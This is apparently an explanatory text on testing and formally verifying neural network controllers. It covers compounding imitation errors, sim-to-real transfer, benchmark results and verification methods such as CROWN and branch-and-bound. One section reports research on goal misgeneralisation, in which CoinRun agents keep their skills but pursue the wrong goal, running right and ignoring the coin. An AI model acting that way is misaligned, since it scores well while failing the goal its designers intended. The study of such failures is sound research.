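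To choose between trained networks, engineers need a test that some of them fail. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some simulated robots had learned to turn a peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again, which needs very precise timing. The developers added random noise to every network's commands and kept the network that still succeeded most often. They report that success under this noise correlated well with performance on the real robot.

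### How small errors compound

Because each command affects the next input, an imitating network's errors can compound. Suppose that the network departs from the expert's command with probability ε per step, measured on the states that the expert visits. A run has T steps, a bad step costs 1 and the expert's steps cost nothing. Until its first error, the network visits the same states as the expert, so the chance that the first error comes at step t is at most ε. After that it may be in a state that no demonstration contains, and in the worst case all the remaining steps, including this one, are bad. There are T − t + 1 of them, so

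expected cost ≤ Σ ε(T − t + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT², summed over t from 1 to T.

With one error per thousand steps, the middle expression gives about 5 bad steps in a run of 100 and about 500 in a run of 1,000. If the controller recovered immediately after each error, the figures would be 0.1 and 1.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) refers to Ross and Bagnell (2010) for the rigorous analysis and proves that, without further assumptions, no learning algorithm can avoid error that grows with the square of the run's length, even if it can query the expert during training. For continuous commands, such as steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, and that longer demonstrations don't help. The vehicle's drift from 0.01 to 5 in 35 steps is a simple case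 of exponential growth.

These are worst cases. The two-neuron controller halves small deviations, so a single small error soon disappears. Whether errors compound depends on how the network behaves just outside its training data and on whether the plant magnifies deviations.

Reinforcement learning removes part of the problem because the network trains on the states that its own errors lead to. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compared three ways of training a robot model, all with similar success in familiar conditions. With new kinds of object or unfamiliar starting poses, the model trained only to imitate real demonstrations did much worse. Adding simulated demonstrations helped, and performance fell least for the model that was also trained in simulation by reinforcement learning.

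### Competent behaviour, wrong goal

A network can also act skilfully in a new situation but do the wrong thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

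They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills, but its behaviour fits a different goal from the one the designers rewarded. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favour either goal. In a further test where the agent could pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it reached the wall.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A program that moved right and jumped at random, without using the image, got it in 55.50 percent.

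Langosco and colleagues found that placing coins randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins throughout the level.

An agent may learn the wrong goal if too few training levels distinguish it from the right one, and the share needed depends on the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three maze games and varied the share of levels in which the two goals require different behaviour. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels followed the wrong goal until this share reached about 1 percent in one game and 10 percent in the other two.

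They also prove that a small share may not be enough. Suppose the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and training stops when the average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible. If the levels that separate the goals make up 2 percent of training or less, an agent can fail all of them and training can still stop. Their remedy is a program that looks for the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward and uses them more often. In one of the two games that had needed a 10 percent share, this program reduced the share needed to 1 percent. In the other, one version of the program did worse than random sampling because it misjudged the best possible reward.

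In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on two different objects in succession. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. The agents' preferences were consistent enough that one score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second, and Brown and Young could predict much of the behaviour from the training history. But a rule learned from one group of agents may fail for another. Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour did, while one of Langosco's agents, trained to reach a yellow line, went to a yellow gem instead of a red line 89 percent of the time.

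### From simulation to hardware

Moving a controller from a simulator to a real machine changes many conditions at once. *Domain randomisation* varies the simulator at random during training, in the hope that real conditions will fall within the range of variation. The Delft team used it for its racing drone. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

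In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues did the same for physics. They varied 95 parameters, including masses, friction and the delay between commands, and trained a recurrent network to push a puck to a target. It performed about as well on a real arm as in simulation. Because such a network has memory, it can infer the current physics from the effects of its earlier commands.

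Later work measured how much randomisation a controller needs and how much performance it loses as a result. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) at the Delft laboratory trained networks to race a 3-inch drone, either keeping its physical parameters fixed or varying them by up to 10, 20 or 30 percent. They also trained a general network on a range wide enough to include a 5-inch drone. Each network then flew the real 3-inch drone three times, for 12 seconds each time.

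| Randomisation in training | Gates passed in matching simulations | Gates passed in real flights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 46, 46, 46 | 5, 5, 7 |
| 10% | 46, 46, 46 | 39, 39, 38 |
| 20% | 43, 43, 43 | 36, 35, 35 |
| 30% | 41, 41, 41 | 37, 37, 37 |
| General network | 42, 42, 42 | 31, 31, 31 |

The network without randomisation earned the highest reward in simulation and was the only one to fail on the real drone. Randomisation of 10 percent was enough to fix this, and more mostly made the drone slower. The networks tuned to the 3-inch drone crashed a simulated 5-inch one in at least 99.8 percent of 1,000 runs, even after 30 percent randomisation, because the two drones differ by more than that. The general network flew both. Unlike Peng's team, the Delft team found no clear benefit from giving the network a record of past states or commands.

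Robot arms show the same gap between simulation and reality. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared networks that differed in the kind of command they produced, such as joint speeds or hand movements. Each succeeded in 98 to 100 percent of simulated runs. On a real arm, two kinds succeeded in every trial, one in 42 percent and one in none.

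A network can also depend on a fault in the simulator. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) traces some failures on hardware to an earlier simulation that gave the gripper pads a friction coefficient of 100. Almost any contact held the object, so networks learned grasps that could not work in reality. Training under the most realistic conditions is not always possible, however. When the developers started training at low friction, the networks failed to learn at all, so the developers settled on a coefficient of 2.

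### Altered scenes for driving and robot models

Experiments with large models that take camera images as input test a wider range of changes. For *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains something unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. This isolates the effect of the change, which tests on real weather often fail to do because the recordings made in rain also come from different places (*The Constant Eye*, 2026).

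Seven learned driving models lost an average of 22.8 percent of their success rate on altered routes. SimLingo, which uses a single front camera, fell from 79.3 to 55.0 percent. PlanT 2.0 fell from 85.0 to 58.0 percent even though the simulator gave it the exact positions of other objects, so poor vision can't explain all the failures.

Scores fell most where the car had to do something rare in the training data, such as stop and wait at a completely blocked road. In one group of routes, a wall stood across the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road on it, and the four best models fell from nearly perfect scores to zero. One of them, TransFuser++, failed even though it also has a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the wall regardless of the picture. On another blocked road, it detected the vehicle ahead but still planned to drive at full speed. A rule-based planner succeeded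 on 95.3 percent of the altered routes, but its developers had extended it for these scenarios, so this mainly shows that the routes are solvable.

*Vision-language-action models* take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot commands. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten of them on simulated tasks and changed one kind of condition at a time. These are the success rates of four models, in percent:

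| Model | Familiar conditions | Camera moved | Starting pose changed | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but some were large, moving the camera up to twice as far away. However, some models also have a camera on the robot's wrist, which the test leaves unchanged. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) masks the wrist camera because a model's reliance on it can conceal poor performance with a moved main camera. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8 percent of runs after the main camera moved.

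Fei and colleagues found that some models barely used their instructions, which may explain why they tolerated rewording. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. The cause is probably the same as in CoinRun. If the scene alone reveals the task during training, the network can succeed without learning to use the words. Other models do react to wording, and *RobustVLA* (2025) reports failures when only synonyms or word order changed.

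### How far wider training helps

Fei and colleagues also retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions. On a larger version of their test, the retrained model's overall success rate was 79.5 percent, compared with 67.9 percent for the baseline model. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent, but success with changed starting poses rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent.

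The kind of variation matters as well as the amount. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that varying the camera position and table height improved results on real robots more than varying the lighting, background or clutter, and that varying all five worked best. For a simulated quadrotor that balances a pendulum, *GzDRL* (2026) reports that varying mass, inertia and motor lag by 10 percent in training raised the average reward under such variation from 440 to 643.

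These gains are averages over conditions that the designers chose to sample. The result of Abdel Sadek and colleagues implies that a network can fail in every case of a rare kind and still have a nearly optimal average. Testers also can't try every combination of conditions, and when Fei and colleagues changed two at once, OpenVLA-OFT did worse than the separate results would predict if the effects were independent. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026), the known theoretical bounds on the loss from simulation to reality under domain randomisation assume a finite set of possible commands, which excludes most robot controllers.

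Perfect results across the sampled range don't establish how far beyond it the controller will succeed. Suppose training varies the drift factor a of the two-neuron loop between 1 and 1.4. The controller then succeeds from every start between −2 and 2. When a is above 1, the unstable fixed points lie at ±1/(a − 1), so they reach ±2 when a is 1.5. If a is 1.6, a vehicle that starts at 2 moves to 2.2, then 2.52, and never returns, and no amount of training could prevent this. An engineer could find the threshold of 1.5 from the equation for the fixed points, but not from any number of successful runs with drift factors up to 1.4.

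## Theoretical reasons why a trained network is hard to check

The threshold of 1.5 was easy to calculate because the two-neuron controller has only three linear pieces. In any ReLU network, each piece covers one region of the input space, throughout which the same neurons are on. Within a region, a verifier can use linear programming, a standard method for problems made of linear equations and inequalities, to quickly check whether the command ever exceeds a limit. A verifier with all the weights could check the regions one by one if there weren't so many of them.

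### How the pieces multiply

The number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. Take a single input x between 0 and 1 and a layer of two neurons that computes

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5).

As x goes from 0 to 1, T(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it has two linear pieces. Feeding T(x) into a second, identical layer gives four pieces, because the output rises and falls once while T(x) rises and again while T(x) falls. Each further layer doubles the number, so ten layers with 20 neurons in total give 1,024 pieces. Putting all 20 neurons in a single layer gives at most 21, because each neuron switches at only one value of x.

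Trained networks usually have far fewer regions than the maximum. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, counted the regions of several networks within a bounded range of inputs. One network with 300 neurons had 39,835 regions, although 300 neurons have 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) on-off combinations. The counts vary widely between networks. A controller for a simulated moon lander, with 8 inputs and 128 neurons, had 734 regions, while a controller from an aerospace benchmark, with 8 inputs and 512 neurons, had 6,370,164.

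For random networks with p inputs and m neurons, Hanin and Rolnick showed that the expected number of linear regions grows roughly as m^p/p!. That number is manageable for a controller with a few inputs, but not for one that takes a camera image, which has thousands. Even counting the regions exactly is a hard problem in general, so engineers often can't tell in advance how many there are.

### A logic puzzle written as a network

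*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) gives a strong reason to think that no method can check every network efficiently, even by ruling out many regions at once instead of listing them. The paper addresses the problem of deciding, given a network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, whether any permitted input produces an output that meets the output constraints. To look for a failure, engineers write the failure as the output constraint, for example "the command exceeds 1".

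This question belongs to NP, the class of problems for which anyone can quickly confirm a "yes" answer, in this case by running the network on the input in question. Katz and colleagues showed that it is *NP-complete*, which means that every other problem in NP can be translated into it. A method that was fast for every network would therefore also solve thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems quickly, which researchers have been unable to do for decades. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

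The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all the clauses. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. The example clause fails only if all three of its parts are 0, so the neuron

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) = ReLU(c − a − b)

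outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Let y₁ be 1 minus the sum of all these clause neurons. Then y₁ reaches 1 exactly when every clause holds.

A network also accepts fractions, however, and these would spoil the translation. If every variable is 0.5, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5, every clause neuron outputs 0, and y₁ is 1 even for a contradictory puzzle. The network therefore needs a second output that exposes fractions. The version printed in *Reluplex* doesn't work, because 0.5 passes it, but the repair is simple. For each variable x, the expression

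ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Let y₂ be the sum of these expressions. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input between 0 and 1 gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.

A yearly competition now tests verification programs on such networks, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Its SAT ReLU benchmark contains 100 random puzzles in this form, half with a solution and half without, with up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. A puzzle with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with c + 2v hidden neurons, so the largest possible network has 700. The benchmark is meant to expose bugs in the verifiers, whose answers can be checked because the designer knows the correct ones beforehand.

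A network can be hard to check even when every neuron is understood. The networks in the construction above have one hidden layer and small whole-number weights, and every neuron has a known function. Yet 100 variables allow 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations of true and false, and no known method always avoids searching an exponentially large number of them.

A single input is enough to show that a network is unsafe, but no known method gives an equally short proof of safety for every safe network. Questions like "is the network safe for all permitted inputs?" are *co-NP-complete*, which means that a "no" answer can be confirmed quickly. For this reason, when two verifiers in the competition disagree, the one that reports a failure must supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it.

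### Adding the loop

So far we have considered a network that computes only one command. In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) studied a ReLU network in a loop with an environment that also follows piecewise-linear rules. They proved that it is *undecidable* whether the loop ever reaches a given set of states when there is no limit on time, which means that no algorithm, however long it runs, can answer the question correctly for every such loop.

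Their proof uses the loop to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite list of rules. The loop's state can store the tape on each side of the head as a single number. If the symbols to the right of the head are 1, 2, 0 and 1, for example, the number can be 0.1201. When the head moves right, the loop multiplies this number by 10 and removes the leading 1, which leaves 0.201. It divides the number for the left side by 10 and adds a new first digit. These steps are linear, and ReLU neurons can select the right one for each symbol. The loop then reaches the state "accept" exactly when the machine halts, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine halts.

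The result holds even for a single starting state and an environment without randomness. It also holds if the plant is linear and the network is the only nonlinear part.

Siegelmann and Sontag proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, and so any computer program, by using the hidden state as the tape. Determining whether a recurrent controller will ever issue a certain command is therefore, in general, as hard as determining whether a program will ever stop.

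Both proofs need exact arithmetic, because a longer tape takes more digits. Real controllers round their numbers. A hidden state of 64 32-bit numbers has at most 2^2048 values, so in principle one could run the controller on a fixed input until its hidden state repeated. But 2^2048 has 617 digits, so this is impractical. Sensor noise matters more, because it would soon overwrite the later digits of any tape that passed through the plant. A real drone is therefore unlikely to behave like the machine in the proof. The theorem still means that a verifier that treats the numbers as exact must limit the time, accept only some kinds of loop, or sometimes fail to answer.

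The question becomes decidable with a time limit. If the plant is piecewise linear and each state has only one successor, k steps of the loop amount to one network about k times as deep, and the problem is again NP-complete. Modelling ten seconds of the Delft racing drone's flight this way would take 5,000 copies of its control network in a row. Akintunde and colleagues also allow several possible next states, as when a pedestrian may stop or walk on, and prove that checking such a loop is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

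### Checking a function that always falls

Engineers can sometimes prove that a system converges to its target without following trajectories. They do this by finding a *Lyapunov function* V, an energy-like function that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that falls along every trajectory. In the two-neuron loop, the distance |x| from the centre of the lane is a Lyapunov function for x between −5 and 5. To check a proposed V, a verifier only has to examine each state once, even though the conclusion covers unlimited time.

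Yarbrough and colleagues use a ReLU network as V and prove that checking it is co-NP-complete. A single state where V does not decrease is enough to reject it, but every known method of confirming that no such state exists takes exponential time in the worst case.

Both conditions on V are hard to check, but for different reasons. A linear function takes its lowest value at a corner, so checking that V is positive only requires checking the corners of the linear regions. This is quick once the corners are known, and the hard part is finding them. Checking that V falls can be hard even inside one region. V has a constant slope there, but its rate of change over time also depends on the plant's equations. If those are quadratic, the verifier has to decide whether a quadratic function reaches zero anywhere in the region, which is NP-complete. A simpler network would not remove this difficulty,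 because it comes from the plant.

### Why many networks are easier

These theorems concern the worst case. They rule out, or make very unlikely, a method that works well on every network, but a given network may be easy to check. The two-neuron loop, for example, has a linear plant and a ReLU controller, like some of the undecidable loops, yet a few lines of algebra showed where all its trajectories go.

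Katz and colleagues tested their program on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, so the program could not try every combination of active and inactive neurons, but it could ignore many of them during its search. Some of the original checks still took days, and a few never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The worst case has not changed since 2017, but the programs and hardware are much better.

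Difficulty also depends on how the network is written, so two controllers with identical behaviour can differ in how hard they are to verify. A verifier can treat a neuron as linear if it stays on, or stays off, for all the permitted inputs. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that fewer neurons stay fixed in this way, which makes the network harder to verify without changing the function it computes.

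Designers can exploit this. A *two-level lattice* network takes the minimum of each of several groups of linear functions and outputs the largest of these minimums. To prove that the output never exceeds a limit, a verifier needs to solve only one linear program per group. The largest such networks in the competition have 64 groups.

Hard cases also occur in practice. For another of the competition's benchmarks, Kaulen took six image classifiers trained with the aim of making proofs possible and posed 60,000 questions about small changes to their input images. One of the best verifiers left 2,994 of them unanswered after 1,000 seconds each. For one task, widening the network raised the unanswered share from 6.6 to 14.3 percent.

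### Properties that nobody can write down

Even a perfect verifier would need a specification. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) describe formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. They ask what the property should be for a network that distinguishes people from other objects. If the property were defined over pixels, it would have to be a formula that is true of exactly those images that show a pedestrian, including one half hidden by a van or wearing a costume. Engineers could use such a formula to detect pedestrians directly, so they would have little need to train a network.

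Verifiers often check *robustness* instead. A network is robust on a given image if its label stays the same whenever no pixel value changes by more than a small amount, such as 1/255 of its range. Checking this does not require a definition of a pedestrian. But it shows only that very similar images get the same label, which may be wrong, and a pedestrian who takes one step usually changes the image by much more than this limit.

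Seshia and colleagues reply that engineers may not need to specify the network. They can specify the behavior of the whole car instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object while it moves. This rule doesn't refer to any learned component. It also makes the definition of a pedestrian less important, because the car must keep its distance from other objects too, such as lamp posts.

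This seems right for the specification, but it moves much of the difficulty into the model of the environment. To prove anything about a camera-steered car's distance from other objects, the verifier needs equations that relate the positions of those objects to the pixels. Seshia and colleagues acknowledge that even listing all the relevant variables in rush-hour traffic may be impossible. If the model instead allows every conceivable behaviour, the verifier reports many crashes that could never happen.

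One partial solution is to train a second network to generate the images. In a competition benchmark in which an aircraft taxis using a camera, the generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent other visual variation. The generated image goes straight into the controller, so the two networks form one network with four inputs, and engineers can state properties in terms of position and heading error. However, the proof covers only images the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

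Seshia and colleagues also propose *specification mining*, in which a program infers a likely specification from observed behaviour. Like a trained network, a mined specification can fit all its data and still be wrong in situations the data don't cover. Seshia and colleagues want mined specifications mainly for testing learned components, where an inexact specification can still be useful.

"Drive considerately" is harder because specifying the whole car's behavior doesn't help much. Engineers can limit how closely the car merges in front of others or how hard it makes them brake, but a car could obey every such limit and still never let a bus pull out. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifications that give a score instead of a yes or no, which suits considerateness because it is a matter of degree. But someone still has to choose the scoring formula, and a network can score well without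 learning the intended goal, as the CoinRun agent did when it earned nearly perfect scores in training while learning to ignore the coin.

In *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) consider it unlikely that anyone will formalise every specification for such complex systems. They put more hope in designs that monitor the system while it runs. A monitor can help with a rule that engineers can state but can't prove the controller will follow, such as a minimum distance. Someone must still define a requirement like consideration for others before a monitor can enforce it.

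## Proofs over a set of starting states and a limited time

A verifier can calculate bounds on a network's outputs without listing its linear pieces. It starts with the permitted range of each input and works out, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each neuron's output. If the final range for the command stays within the specified limit, the proof is complete.

### Bounds on a network's output

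*Interval bound propagation* keeps only the lowest and highest possible output of each neuron. In the two-neuron loop, the controller computes

u = ReLU(0.7x + 1) − ReLU(0.7x − 1) − 1.

If x lies between 1 and 2, the output of the first neuron lies between 1.7 and 2.4 and that of the second between 0 and 0.4. The command is therefore at least 1.7 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.3 and at most 2.4 − 0 − 1 = 1.4. These bounds are correct, but the true range is 0.7 to 1, so they are too loose to prove that the command never exceeds 1. The command can't reach 1.4, because x would have to be 2 in the first neuron and below 1.43 in the second.

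*Linear bounds* avoid this by keeping x in the formulas. CROWN, a method that Everett describes and many verifiers now use, calculates two linear functions of the network's inputs, one that never exceeds the output and one that never falls below it. The first neuron here stays on over the whole range, so it is already linear. The second neuron's input, z = 0.7x − 1, runs from −0.3 to 0.4, so the neuron may be on or off. Over that range, its output lies below the straight line between its end points and above any line through zero with a slope α between 0 and 1:

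αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (4/7)(z + 0.3).

The upper line gives u ≥ 0.3x + 0.4, which is at least 0.7. The lower line with α = 1 gives u ≤ 1, and together these bounds give the exact range. With α = 0, the lower line gives only u ≤ 0.7x, which can reach 1.4. An extension called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically.

A deep network is harder to handle than two neurons, because every undecided neuron adds some error and later layers can magnify it. The error also grows with the range of inputs, because a straight line fits a bent function less well over a longer stretch.

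### Splitting a problem into cases

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can use *branch-and-bound*, which divides the problem and calculates new bounds for each part. Suppose the verifier has used α = 0 and can't rule out a command of 1.4. It then considers the two states of the undecided neuron separately. If the neuron is off, x is at most 1/0.7, so the command, 0.7x, is at most 1. If the neuron is on, the terms in x cancel and the command is exactly 1. Neither case allows a command above 1, so the proof is complete.

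In a larger network, the verifier drops every case that its bounds settle and splits the others again. It stops when no cases remain, when it finds an input that violates the specification, or when time runs out. The number of cases can double with each round of splits, as expected from the NP-completeness result, so the running time depends heavily on how early the bounds settle each case.

The verifier can split an input's range instead of a neuron. Everett points out that halving the range of every input produces 2^n boxes for n inputs, so this works best when only a few inputs vary. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of large ones.

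Many verifiers look for a violation before they attempt a proof. They start from a permitted input and change it step by step in the direction that brings the output closest to breaking the specification. This search usually takes much less computation than a proof.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The ACAS Xu networks have been a standard test of these methods since 2017. Each of the 45 networks receives five numbers that describe an aircraft and a nearby intruder, such as their speeds and courses, and scores five advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The pilot or autopilot keeps the present course if the advisory is "clear of conflict" and turns otherwise.

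Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that certain networks always report "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away and never report it when the intruder is close and on a collision course. There are ten such properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which gives 186 problems.

Three verifiers solved all 186 of these problems in VNN-COMP 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, the property holds in 139 of them, and the verifiers found an input that violates it in each of the other 47.

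A deliberately basic verifier called SuperSimple shows how much splitting contributes. It searches for a violation and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, but it never splits the problem. It found 38 of the 47 violations but proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold. The three best verifiers, which all split the problem using branch-and-bound, also proved the remaining 85.

The main part of the competition had 3,373 problems from 24 benchmarks, including image classifiers, power grids and aircraft maintenance. The organisers weighted all benchmarks equally and penalised a wrong answer 15 times as heavily as they rewarded a right one. Thirteen verifiers took part. These are the top four and SuperSimple:

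| Place | Verifier | Problems solved | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% |
| 3 | PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46% |

α,β-CROWN combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It also won in 2025, when NeuralSAT came second, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report.

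Vibecheck was new in 2026, and AI wrote most of it. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most of its methods come from earlier verifiers, though its developers think its way of splitting problems on a graphics processor may be new. Its result suggests that a research group no longer needs years to program a fast verifier. Ladner and colleagues recorded no wrong answers from it.

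A verifier's success on a large network depends heavily on how small a set of inputs the question covers. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, but the questions about it concern small changes to individual images, and some allow only a single pixel to change. Another benchmark concerns an indoor robot's vision, with networks of up to 7.4 million parameters. A network must recognise the same object after the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. In the experiments of Fei and colleagues, the camera moved up to twice as far away.

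### From one decision to a whole encounter

Whether two aircraft miss each other depends on how the pilot responds, how the aircraft moves and what the network advises next, so proving that the network gives the right advisory is not enough to prove that they will. A second yearly competition, ARCH-COMP, covers such closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the competition's results for neural network controllers.

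One of its benchmarks, VerticalCAS, tests a related collision-avoidance system in a closed loop. Nine small networks advise the pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. The test starts with an aircraft descending towards the altitude of an intruder about 130 feet below. The specification requires the vertical gap to stay above 100 feet at each one-second step for the next ten seconds.

Each advisory leaves the pilot some choice of acceleration. If the pilot always chooses the middle value, the verifiers prove the specification for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second but find violations at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always chooses the value that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder, only the slowest descent is safe. The networks are the same in every case, so no proof about the networks alone could show which encounters are safe.

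### How the error grows around a loop

A program that verifies a loop over-approximates the reachable set one step at a time, so its errors can accumulate.

The two-neuron loop follows x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − u(t). Suppose x starts between 1 and 2, and the verifier has found the exact range of commands, 0.7 to 1. The term 1.2x lies between 1.2 and 2.4, so plain interval arithmetic puts the next state between 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 and 2.4 − 0.7 = 1.7, while the true range is [0.5, 1.4]. After another step, interval arithmetic gives [−0.76, 1.9], and the true range is [0.25, 0.7].

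The bounds on the command were exact, so the error comes entirely from how the verifier combined them with the state. A next state of 0.2 would require the vehicle to be at 1 and receive the command 1, but at 1 the command is always 0.7. Plain intervals lose this connection between state and command because they store the ranges of x and u separately.

After five steps the calculated interval is [−4.95, 6.25]. It includes states beyond the unstable fixed point at 5, from which the vehicle would never return, so the verifier could not prove the loop safe. Yet the loop works, and every actual trajectory is by then between 0.03 and 0.09, close to the centre of the lane.

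Everett measured the same effect on a system with a position and a speed, steered by a network with ten neurons. He compared the box each method calculated with the smallest box around a sample of simulated states. Calculating the range of commands with CROWN and then moving the system forward separately gave a box with about 650,000 times the area of this reference box. Analysing the network and the plant together reduced the factor to about 1,600. Splitting the starting set into 16 parts reduced it to 35, and the whole calculation took about a quarter of a second.

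### Keeping the state and the command together

Linear bounds can preserve the connection if the verifier substitutes them into the plant's equation before it works out any numbers. In the two-neuron loop, u ≥ 0.3x + 0.4 gives

x(t+1) ≤ 1.2x(t) − 0.3x(t) − 0.4 = 0.9x(t) − 0.4,

which is at most 1.4 for starts up to 2. For the other end, u ≤ 0.7x gives x(t+1) ≥ 0.5x(t), which is at least 0.5. The result is the true set. The bound u ≤ 0.7x came from the slope α = 0, which was a poor choice for limiting the command but is the best one for limiting the next state.

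A *zonotope* stores the same kind of connection in a different form. It describes a set by a centre plus multiples of unknown numbers, each between −1 and 1. The interval from 1 to 2 becomes x = 1.5 + 0.5ε₁. When the verifier replaces an undecided neuron with a linear approximation, it adds another unknown for the error. After one step of the loop, a standard version of this calculation gives

x = 0.864 + 0.45ε₁ + 0.086ε₂,

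where ε₂ represents the approximation error. The state and the command share these unknowns, so the parts that they have in common can cancel in the next step.

These are the sets that each method gives for starts between 1 and 2:

| Method | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 5 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain intervals | [0.2, 1.7] | [−0.76, 1.9] | [−4.95, 6.25] |
| Zonotope | [0.33, 1.4] | [0.16, 0.7] | [0.02, 0.09] |
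| Linear bounds with the best slopes | [0.5, 1.4] | [0.25, 0.7] | [0.03, 0.09] |
| True set | [0.5, 1.4] | [0.25, 0.7] | [0.03, 0.09] |

The zonotope's error shrinks after the first step because the controller halves it along with every real deviation. A stabilising controller can therefore help the verifier, but only if the method tracks how the command depends on the state.

Most real plants also have nonlinear equations. A drone's equations contain sines and cosines of its angles, and they describe continuous motion between commands. A *Taylor model* approximates such a function by a polynomial and adds an interval guaranteed to contain the error. For angles of up to 0.5 radians, for example, sin x equals x − x³/6 with an error of at most 0.00026. For a moving system, the polynomial expresses the present state in terms of the starting state and the time, so the verifier doesn't have to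 reduce the set to a box after each step.

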